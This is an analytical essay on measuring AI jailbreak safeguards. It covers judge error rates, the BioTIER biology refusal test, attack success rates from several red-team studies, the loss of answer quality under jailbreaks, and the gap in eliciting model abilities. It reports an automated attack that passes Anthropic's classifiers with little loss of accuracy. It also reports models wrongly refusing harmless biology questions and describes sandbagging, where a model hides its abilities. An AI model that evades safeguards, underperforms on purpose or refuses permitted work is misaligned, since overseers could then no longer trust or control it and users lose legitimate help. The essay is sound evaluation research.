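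Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous. The adult-content category included a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one clearly prohibited by OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. If Chouldechova and colleagues are right about the policy, most of those successes were answers to borderline or allowed requests.

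An audit like this depends on the auditors' own reading of the policy, and others could easily disagree with them when seven of the ten cases are borderline. Still, the audit shows that the success rate on plain requests is a useful check on the test itself. If a model that refuses most dangerous requests answers nearly everything in one category, someone should read the prompts before concluding anything about the model.

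### Errors by the judge

A judge makes two kinds of error. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of genuine successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For a test with one attempt per goal, the expected result is

expected rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, but the judge finds one model's responses harder to classify than the other's. On the first model's responses it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, and on the second's 0.76 and 0.16. The expected rates are then

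0.90 · 0.5 + 0.30 · 0.5 = 0.60
0.76 · 0.5 + 0.16 · 0.5 = 0.46

The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so a study that reported only the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem. Readers would conclude that the second model was considerably safer.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), who scored the same attacks on two Anthropic models with two judges. The success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge built on ChatGPT. At least one of the judges must have made very different errors on the two models.

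The errors can also vary between jailbreaks. Some methods add strings of near-gibberish to a prompt, which can make the model write something that looks like compliance but has no harmful content. A judge that counts these responses as successes will overrate the methods that produce more of them. Huang and colleagues noticed that their judge had flagged responses containing only the software's internal markers, and filtered these out.

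False positives inflate the attack success rate much more when the attacker gets repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, independently each time, and the attacker gets 50 tries per goal, a model that never gave a forbidden answer would still appear to fail on 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of the goals.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

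α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example above, the correction gives 0.5 for both models. To use it, someone has to label a sample of responses by hand for each model and each jailbreak, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely check the judge separately for each model. The correction also needs more precise estimates of the judge's error rates as models get safer. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01, an observed rate of 1.4% implies a true rate of about 0.4%, but if the FPR is zero, the true rate is about 1.6%. Distinguishing an FPR of zero from one of 1% takes hundreds of labelled responses.

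All of this assumes that the success criterion is clear enough for people to label responses consistently. Many studies never write one down, so two careful people might disagree about whether a vague answer, or a correct one accompanied by warnings, counts as a success. Most judges also don't check whether the answer is accurate enough to use.

### BioTIER

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that avoids several of these problems by using a simpler measure. It checks whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions when a person just asks them, without jailbreaks, follow-up messages or invented roles to get round a refusal. The team works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

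Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed unanimous approval through three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer, according to SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from vetted specialists who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
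| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

A model should therefore refuse the first 398 prompts when an ordinary user sends them and answer the remaining 144. The harmless set includes general or widely known information about risky subjects, to test whether a model can tell a question that sounds dangerous from one that is. The prompts also vary in length, tone and directness, so that a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

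Marshall and colleagues sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. They recorded a refusal if the provider's software reported that it had blocked the exchange. Otherwise, three smaller models voted on whether the response contained the specific content the user had asked for. A response with that content counted as an answer even if it was incomplete or came with warnings, while one with only general or related information counted as a refusal. The three judges agreed on about 96% of the responses they scored.

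The models correctly refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the hazardous prompts. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%. GPT-5 refused 73.4%. Among the open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%, and each of the three Mistral models refused about 10%.

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the models that refused hazardous prompts most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the harmless prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Most of the harmless questions these two refused were close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous. These results suggest that a very high refusal rate for hazardous prompts leads mostly to wrong refusals near that boundary, and much less to refusals of ordinary biology questions.

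"Correct" here means correct by SecureBio's standard. A developer may have decided that the public should have some of the material in the dual-use set, and a model that provides it is then following the developer's policy. Some models' low scores may therefore reflect a decision not to restrict this material as well as a failure to enforce restrictions. The distinction doesn't affect what information the public can get, but it matters to anyone using the scores to judge how well a company's safeguards work.

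The averages also hide a gap that all the companies seem to share. A single theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four best models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses 96.4% of hazardous prompts overall, but that figure would be of little use to someone interested in this theme.

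An attacker also doesn't have to use a single model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and adding five other permissive models raised the total to 388. The success rate for getting an answer from any model was therefore at least 97.5%, regardless of how often the strictest models refused. An attacker who needed the abilities of the leading closed models would do less well. The four that Marshall and colleagues tested in July together answered about 60% of the prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered none that the other three hadn't.

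Marshall and colleagues first tested the four models in May and repeated the tests on 2 July with identical prompts and grading.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May | Hazardous prompts refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Results for three of the four models changed by 12 to 28 points within weeks. Chance can't explain this, since even 12 points means a changed response to about 48 of the 398 prompts. Results on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. In May, the model itself wrote all of Gemini's refusals. By July, almost all of them were blocks by Google's software, so Google had probably added a new or stricter filter.

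SecureBio has since begun to repeat the test regularly. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), published on 12 November, the largest change was in the share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered, which rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% a week later. The model still refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts. Over roughly the same month, the share of hazardous prompts that Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio traced both changes to how often the provider's software blocked an exchange. Anthropic says it has continued to reduce false positives in its safety classifiers, which fits the result for Opus 5.5.

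Even after that improvement, Opus 5.5 answered a smaller share of the harmless prompts than any of the 52 models in the original study. A safety report that gave only its 99% refusal rate would not show the improvement, which made the model noticeably more useful to a biology student. The date of a test matters just as much. GPT-5.5's May result was out of date by July, and a table that puts one company's May score beside another's July score may reflect different stages of filtering more than differences between the models.

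### Why current tests disagree

People quote figures from BioTIER, Gray Swan's tracker and Cisco's tests as evidence of how safe current models are. Gray Swan tests models with jailbreak attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, some in one message and some over several, and publishes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, it reported a chance of 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons for GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%.

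Cisco's figures look much worse. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, none newer than GPT-5.4. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also attacked it in conversations, where the attacker could adapt to each reply. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 2.74% with single prompts and 24.68% in conversations, and for Gemini 3 Pro it was 18.10% and 73.35%.

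| | BioTIER | Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks | Cisco's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hazardous biology | Chemical and biological weapons | Many kinds of content, including murder, bomb threats and prompt extraction |
| Form of attack | Plain request, one message | Jailbreaks, one or several messages | Adaptive attack over several messages |
| Published figure | Share of requests refused, averaged over ten runs | Chance of a break within one attempt | Share of attacks that succeeded |

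A model that resists most attacks in one test can still answer many plain hazardous requests in another if the tests cover different subjects. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered about 59% of BioTIER's plain hazardous requests, yet only 13.53% of Cisco's attacks on it in conversation succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 answered about 6% of the BioTIER requests, and 16.20% of Cisco's attacks on it succeeded. Opus was therefore much stricter than Haiku on BioTIER, but the two were about level on Cisco's test. Anthropic concentrates its strictest biology safeguards on its most capable models, which would affect the BioTIER results much more than Cisco's.

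The tests also cover different parts of a system. BioTIER counts a block by the provider as a refusal, and those blocks caused its largest recorded changes. Conley and Chang aimed to measure the underlying models' behaviour and say their results don't describe finished products with system prompts and content filters. Their 24.68% rate for GPT-5.4 may therefore overstate what a user of a well-protected product would get. They also chose some prompts because these had worked before, so they warn against treating the rates as estimates of how often such failures happen in the world.

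The difference between Cisco's two sets of rates probably doesn't come only from letting the attacker continue the conversation, because the two sets also appear to use different prompts and categories. The single prompts include many that rely on known tricks. For three Amazon models, the rate was 26 to 35 points lower in conversation than for single prompts, which would be odd if the attacks were otherwise the same. Grok 4.1 Fast offers a cleaner comparison, because it faced the same conversational attacks with its reasoning mode on and off. The attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on, so a report needs to state the mode for the rate to be clear.

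An attack success rate also depends on whether attacks or conversations are counted. Conley and Chang recorded 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 per conversation, and their rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, that rate was about 11%. If the successful attacks were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, about 11% of the model's conversations included one, but if they were spread as evenly as possible, the figure could be over 50%. Attacks in the same conversation also aren't independent, which makes the rate less certain. Each model faced about 466 attacks, so the margin of error on an 11% rate would be about three points if the attacks were independent. Treating each model's 97 or so conversations as the sample doubles that margin.

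Press coverage has added to the confusion. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* cites the July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reporting that Cisco researchers got potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. It gives neither a success rate nor a number of attempts, so readers can tell that such answers were obtainable but not how often. The Next Web ran the same story under a headline saying that success rates "hit 88%". That number matches the highest rate in Cisco's May report, which was for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and covered every kind of content. It probably has nothing to do with biological weapons or the three chatbots in the story.

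Cisco also sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits from a finding that models are unsafe without extra protection. That is a reason to look for confirmation from others, but its general claim that persistence helps attackers is well supported, partly because each additional attempt is another chance to succeed. The size of the effect is much less certain.

Of the three, BioTIER is the best guide to what ordinary users can get by asking, since it tests complete systems as providers run them. Gray Swan's figures are more relevant to a skilled attacker's chances on recent models, though they describe only a single attempt. Neither result can be converted into the other, because a model might refuse 99% of plain requests and still have a weakness that a practised attacker can use every time.

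### What zero successes rules out

As safeguards improve, more tests will end with no successes at all. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest value of p that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

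| Independent attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A team whose 300 attempts all fail can rule out a success rate much above 1%. But at 1% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this person's chance is below 5%, the team must show that the rate per attempt is below about 0.05%, which takes around 6,000 attempts without a success.

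The top row applies to individual BioTIER prompts. A model that refuses a prompt all ten times might still answer it a quarter of the time over many more tries. The average over 398 prompts is much more certain than the result for any one prompt, so BioTIER is more reliable for ranking models than for certifying that a particular request is safe.

Independence matters even more here. If ten red-teamers each make 100 attempts and all of them fail, the upper limit is 0.3%, provided the attempts were independent. But if each person had only one idea and rephrased it 100 times, the team has tried ten ideas, and up to 26% of such ideas might work. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, so it helps to report how many distinct approaches the team tried. A judge that misses some successes also raises the limit. With a TPR of 0.76, zero observed successes in 300 attempts are consistent with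 a true rate of up to about 1.3%.

The limit also holds only for attempts like the ones in the test, so it doesn't cover a kind of jailbreak that someone invents later.

### Reporting a comparable rate

There is still no agreed way to judge how biological safeguards compare across models and deployments, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies define what they measure, check that their prompts really are harmful and publish the judge's performance for each model and jailbreak. Together with the problems in the recent tests, this suggests that a report should state at least the following:

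- Where the goals came from, whose policy makes them forbidden, and how many of them the model achieves on a plain request. Results for each goal or theme should accompany the average, so that readers can see a gap like the one BioTIER found.
- What counts as success, including how the judge should treat partial answers, answers with warnings and related information.
- The judge's TPR and FPR for each model and each type of attack, measured against human labels.
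- The exact system and the date: the model version, reasoning mode, temperature and system prompt, and whether the provider's filters were on. Blocks by filters and refusals by the model need separate counts.
- What one attempt is, how many attempts each goal received, and whether the attacker could adapt. A study of a new jailbreak should give the plain request the same number of attempts.
- The number of independent units behind the margin of error, whether these are goals, testers or conversations.
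- The share of harmless requests that the same system answered on the same day.

A report could meet nearly all of these without publishing any dangerous prompts. The prompts themselves are harder to share. SecureBio gives its set only to organisations with a legitimate reason to use it, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Both have good reasons, but outsiders then can't check whether the requests are as harmful as they should be. Chouldechova and colleagues found the problem with the 160 public prompts through that kind of check. Organisations with private sets could audit a sample of each other's prompts, then run both sets on the same version of a model on the same day. If the results still differed, the cause would have to be the prompts, the attacks or the judges, and the organisations could change these one at a time to find out which.

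## Do answers keep their quality when a refusal is bypassed?

If jailbreaks make a model worse at the task, a high attack success rate overstates the danger. For example, if a red team gets answers to 90% of its forbidden requests but only a fifth of those answers are correct, an attacker could rely on the answers to just 18% of the requests.

Anthropic takes answer quality into account in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. One part of the rating is "capability gain", or how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Unreliable output lowers this score, because an attacker who must pick out the few good answers needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. A jailbreak with zero capability gain goes into the lowest of five bands, however easy it is to find or use.

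### Measuring the loss

Researchers call the drop in quality the jailbreak tax. If the questions have known answers, they can measure it as

relative loss = (plain accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / plain accuracy

where plain accuracy is the model's score when someone simply asks the questions. In an invented case, a model gets 60% right when asked plainly and 45% right under a jailbreak. It has lost 15 percentage points, and its relative loss is 15/60, or 25%. For a model that started at 30%, losing 15 points would be a relative loss of 50%.

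This formula understates the loss of knowledge on multiple-choice tests, since random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Subtracting 25 percentage points from both scores in the example leaves 35% and 20%, a loss of 43%. The main studies of the jailbreak tax don't make this correction.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, described the effect as surprising. They had tried to reproduce a published jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% on GPT-4 and found that the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then paid people to rate 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1. An automated judge that searched only for refusal phrases scored the responses 0.48 higher on average than the people did, because it gave full marks to anything that didn't refuse.

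Souly and colleagues built a better judge, which gives a refusal zero and scores any other response by averaging how specific and how convincing it is. Its scores were on average within about 0.01 of the human ratings. But a wrong answer can be both specific and convincing, and the judge or a rater without expert knowledge might miss the error.

### Making models refuse harmless questions

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided that problem by using biology and maths questions with known answers. Models normally answer such questions, so the team had to make them refuse. In some tests they used a system prompt instructing the model to decline the subject, and in others they fine-tuned the model on examples of refusals. They also reworded some maths problems to seem to be about crimes such as drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing safety training.

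The team then tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions, using Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The relative loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 94% of the grade-school maths problems right, so a 92% loss would reduce that to about 8%.

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether learning to refuse had itself damaged the models. Accuracy returned to normal under a baseline that simply countered the added instruction to refuse, so the jailbreaks must have caused most of the loss. In one example, the model correctly answered 20 to a word problem about two workers' earnings. Under a jailbreak, it solved a version about smuggling step by step, but misapplied some of the pay rises and answered 7. A judge looking for refusals would have counted this answer as a success.

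Jailbreaks that got answers equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so a jailbreak's success rate didn't indicate how good its answers were. The loss was about as high in the largest Llama model as in the smaller ones. Harder maths didn't clearly increase it either. Two of the jailbreaks reduced accuracy most on the grade-school problems, although one of them still removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems.

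These losses cover only the questions that a model answered, so they measure a change in k, the chance that an attempt is correct, and leave out s, the chance that the model attempts an answer. That is the right choice for studying quality, but it can bias the comparison. One jailbreak got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biology questions. If those questions were easier or harder than the rest, comparing accuracy on them with the model's plain accuracy on the whole set would give a misleading loss.

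The team had just added most of the refusals itself, and these may be shallower than the ones a developer trains into a model over months. Only the test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used a company's own safety training. In that test, two jailbreaks got answers to more than 99% of the reworded maths problems, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

### Smaller losses in stronger models

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a larger test at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They collected 28 jailbreaks from government red-teamers, published research and the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. They applied each jailbreak to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, on five multiple-choice tests used as proxies for harmful biological ability. They also ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting, which lets it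 reason at length before answering.

Averaged over all the jailbreaks and tests, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of the accuracy it had without a jailbreak. Losses calculated from the published scores are about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Opus 4.6 on its normal setting. At maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%.

| Test | Benefit of reasoning first | Haiku 4.5, plain → jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, plain → jailbroken | Relative loss |
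|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (weapons-related biology) | 1.1 points | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 6.8 points | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT (virology, text questions only) | 7.5 points | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 17.2 points | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |
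| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.7 points | 64.6% → 39.1% | 40% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |

The cloning test accounts for nearly two thirds of the 7.7%, and the average over the other four tests is about 3.5%. Every plain score on the cloning test is a multiple of 1/33, so it probably had only 33 questions, of which Opus 4.6 got 32 right.

That test also shows why the loss alone is a poor measure of danger. Turning on maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's score from 75.8% to 97.0% without a jailbreak and from 62.7% to 73.2% with one. The relative loss grew from 17% to 25%, even though an attacker would have got more correct answers. On all five tests, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. An assessment of a jailbroken model's danger should therefore give more weight to how well the model still performs than to how much it has lost.

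An average over 28 jailbreaks also includes many that a competent attacker would discard. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond without a jailbreak, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another, relative losses of 34% and 56%. Sonnet 4.5 had the same score without a jailbreak in Zhu and colleagues' test and lost 24% on average, so the choice of attack can matter more than the choice of model.

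Zhu and colleagues count every question in a test, including any the model didn't answer, while Nikolić and colleagues count only the answered ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right when asked plainly, but under a jailbreak it refuses 20 and gets 64 of the other 80 right. Nikolić and colleagues would report no loss, because 64 out of 80 is still 80%. Zhu and colleagues would report a 20% loss, because 64 correct answers is 20% fewer than 80. Some of Haiku 4.5's large loss could therefore come from refusals or garbled replies. The counting rule doesn't explain why the strongest models lost so little, because it could only have made their losses look bigger.

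### Reasoning, prompt length and the way of asking

Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test requires by comparing a model's plain score when it had to answer immediately with its best score when it could reason first. The difference was smallest on WMDP and largest on GPQA Diamond. Jailbreaks lowered scores by a relative 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, averaged over all the models. Jailbreaks apparently impair reasoning more than they impair factual recall.

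For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ranking the tests by how much they benefit from reasoning gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much scores fell under the jailbreak, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that five tests are too few to rely on. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the scores in the table give a correlation of only 0.60, because GPQA Diamond benefits most from reasoning but its score fell little. Haiku 4.5 showed almost no pattern, with large losses on every test. It often failed to understand the jailbroken prompt, so it never got as far as the reasoning.

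Prompt length was a better predictor. The more tokens a jailbreak added to the question, the larger the loss tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across the 28 jailbreaks. The link also held within each of the two broad families of jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues distinguish, so it wasn't just due to differences between them. Once they allowed for length, they found no clear effect from how unusual the text was. Length may be a stand-in for complexity, because elaborate jailbreaks need more text and give the model more instructions to follow.

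Prompt length may also explain some of the apparent effect of reasoning. The median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens on the cloning test, compared with 1,300 to 2,200 on the other tests, and the strongest model's one large loss was on the cloning test. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to pad easy recall questions to the same length and see whether the model starts getting them wrong.

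The wording around the question also affected accuracy. For each jailbreak, and for the plain questions, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as requesting it immediately or asking for an explanation first, and kept the best score. Each way was best in at least 3% and at most 20.2% of the 840 combinations of model, test and jailbreak. Using only one would have lowered the measured accuracy by several points for most jailbreaks. A red team that finds a jailbreak, tries one phrasing and gets poor answers has therefore learned little about how good the answers could be. Haiku 4.5 most often did best with an immediate answer, whereas the strongest models gained more from instructions to work in stages, so a phrasing that suits one model may not suit another.

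### Getting past the classifiers

A jailbreak that preserves accuracy is useless if the developer's classifiers block it. Zhu and colleagues separately tested the 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, using 25 harmful biology requests and the three models the classifiers protect. Most no longer get through, with evasion rates near zero. Several complex ones got between 52% and 92% of the exchanges through but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, so for those the jailbreak tax works as a second line of defence.

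One automated attack was an exception. It got 92% to 100% of its exchanges past the classifier (23 to 25 out of 25), and the relative loss of accuracy on the five tests was under 5% for all three models, including 2% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier didn't reduce accuracy more, so a developer can't assume that stronger classifiers will force attackers to accept worse answers.

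However, the evasion rate counts every exchange that the classifier didn't block, possibly including some where the model itself refused. The accuracy figures come from harmless questions, which the models would have answered anyway. The experiment didn't measure how many accurate answers to harmful requests reached the user. Even after a jailbreak stops a model from refusing, the model might answer harmful questions more vaguely than harmless ones, and a test using only harmless questions wouldn't detect that. Zhu and colleagues assume that the accuracy losses they found on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

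They conclude that a safety case for a frontier model shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making the answers much worse. This is reasonable for short questions, because a developer would have to show that every practical jailbreak makes answers much worse, and a single exception would disprove this. Anthropic was testing its own models and classifiers, but this is less of a concern than usual because the result is awkward for the company. The larger problem is that all the models come from one developer and may share training features that make them unusually good at handling complicated prompts.

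*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) adds a little more evidence. It reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken. The researchers work at FAR.AI, which didn't develop the model, but they give no accuracy figures, so their result can't be compared with the others.

### Larger losses on longer tasks

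Zhu and colleagues also adapted nine of the jailbreaks to a biology test in which an agent searches, runs tools and delegates work to copies of itself. They ran 30 tasks with each jailbreak on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so refusals should have had little effect on the scores. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks reduced this score by a mean of 40.0% in relative terms, compared with 8–15% for the same model on the question-and-answer tests. Losses from individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

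We would expect a larger loss on long tasks if small errors accumulate. If a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole task 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the rate per step to 90%, a relative loss of about 5%, the agent will complete the task about 35% of the time, a relative loss of 42%. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but didn't test it. Real agents can also sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

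It would be risky to treat the 40% as protection. Zhu and colleagues call the test preliminary, and they adapted the jailbreaks in only one way. The automated attack did little damage on the short questions but much more here, which they attribute to how they set it up. A determined attacker would presumably fix that. An attacker could also break the work into short questions and do the planning themselves, though that takes time and skill that a novice may not have. On the other hand, the agents followed the jailbreaks' instructions only part of the time, and might have lost more if they had complied fully. A monitor would also probably have caught much of what they wrote.

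### Do the two studies conflict?

The gap between 92% and 7.7% is misleading because the first figure is the worst result in one study and the second is an average from another. Even in 2025, some jailbreaks barely reduced the quality of Llama 3.1 70B's answers. The studies do disagree about whether more capable models lose less quality. Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend between the small and large Llama models, whereas Zhu and colleagues found one across the Claude models for almost every jailbreak they tried.

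Both findings could be correct, because the two sets of models hardly overlap in strength. The largest Llama model scored 82.8% on the weapons-related biology questions when asked plainly, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model in the later study, scored 82.2%. If losses stay high up to about that level and then fall, both results would be expected. Zhu and colleagues found a sharp fall just above Haiku 4.5 for one family of jailbreaks. However, losses under the more complicated jailbreaks fell gradually, and a single biology score is a crude measure of a model's strength.

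The two studies also used different jailbreaks. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from methods that reword each request, while all 28 jailbreaks in the later study use fixed templates. Nikolić and colleagues instructed the rewording software to leave the question itself unchanged, but it may not always have done so. If it dropped a number from a maths problem, even a perfect model would get the answer wrong. Such losses wouldn't shrink as models improve, and the later study would have missed them. Model strength may not explain the whole difference between the studies. Claude 3.5 Haiku's worst loss in 2025 was 26%, which is less than the newer Haiku 4.5's average loss a year later, though the questions and jailbreaks were different.

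The disagreement about difficult tasks is easier to resolve. Nikolić and colleagues compared easy and hard maths, but even grade-school word problems take several steps. Zhu and colleagues compared tests that need reasoning with tests that mostly need recall. Both results could occur if a jailbreak disrupts multi-step reasoning, however hard the steps are.

The studies mostly describe models of different strength under different attacks. The later study is the better guide to how a leading model answers short questions today, and Zhu and colleagues expect future models to lose even less quality. That study is much weaker evidence that ability alone explains the smaller loss, since the Claude models also differ in how Anthropic trained them.

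An independent team could settle the matter by running both sets of jailbreaks and both sets of questions on the same models, including the three Llama models, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and a range of weak and strong models from at least one other developer. The team should report refusals separately from wrong answers, calculate the loss under both counting rules, and check whether each reworded request still contains everything needed to answer the question. If ability is the cause, the loss from each jailbreak should fall as models get stronger, whichever company made them. If the rewording methods still ruin Opus 4.6's answers to intact questions, the low average in the later study depends heavily on which jailbreaks it included.

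The most informative part of the replication would need help from developers. Nikolić and colleagues ask them to give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. Experts could then ask such a version dangerous questions directly, ask the released model the same questions using a jailbreak, and grade both sets of answers in a secure setting. The comparison would show whether losses in quality on harmless questions predict losses on harmful ones, as both studies largely had to assume.

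## Does a failure to elicit show that the ability is absent?

Researchers can measure how much a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy because they choose questions they know the model can answer. An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability doesn't have that knowledge. If every prompt fails, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have failed to bring it out. Evaluators call the possible shortfall the elicitation gap:

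elicitation gap = best performance the model could have given − best performance the evaluation got

The evaluation supplies only the last figure, so the evaluator needs some other reason to think that the gap is small.

### Four reasons why prompts fail

A model that solves almost none of a set of difficult programming problems may never have learned how. It is right to say that the model can't solve them only if that is the reason it failed.

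The ability may be present but need a prompt or a tool that the evaluator didn't try. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier research in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator whose prompts happened to give that impression would have underrated those models without any sign of the error.

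Safety training may also suppress the ability. A refusal is easy to recognise, but a vague or incomplete answer can look like ignorance.

Finally, the model may be sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe several ways this could happen. A future model might hide its abilities for strategic reasons, or a dishonest developer might train a model to fail safety tests. Careless training could have a similar effect. For example, a developer who trains a model not to refuse might remove only the open refusals, leaving a model that attempts dangerous tasks but does them badly.

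Evaluators have three main remedies, and none of them works against every cause:

| Why the prompts failed | Better prompts and tools | Helpful-only version | Fine-tuning on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed a good prompt | Can make this unlikely | Little help | Usually works if the examples are good |
| Safety training suppresses the ability | Sometimes works | Usually works, though some reluctance may remain | Usually works |
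| The model underperforms on purpose | Unreliable | Unreliable | Often works if the training covers the affected task |

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't supply the ability itself, for example by including a French dictionary.

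Under this definition, as on the floor view, failed prompts can never fully prove that a model lacks an ability. The definition also excludes abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out, so it is too narrow for a model whose parameters anyone can download.

### Weak searches in developers' reports

An evaluator can badly underrate a model without any sandbagging. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects examples from large developers’ reports. Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis.

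The most extreme example comes from Meta's cybersecurity tests. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta was wrong to treat the low scores as evidence that it lacked dangerous abilities.

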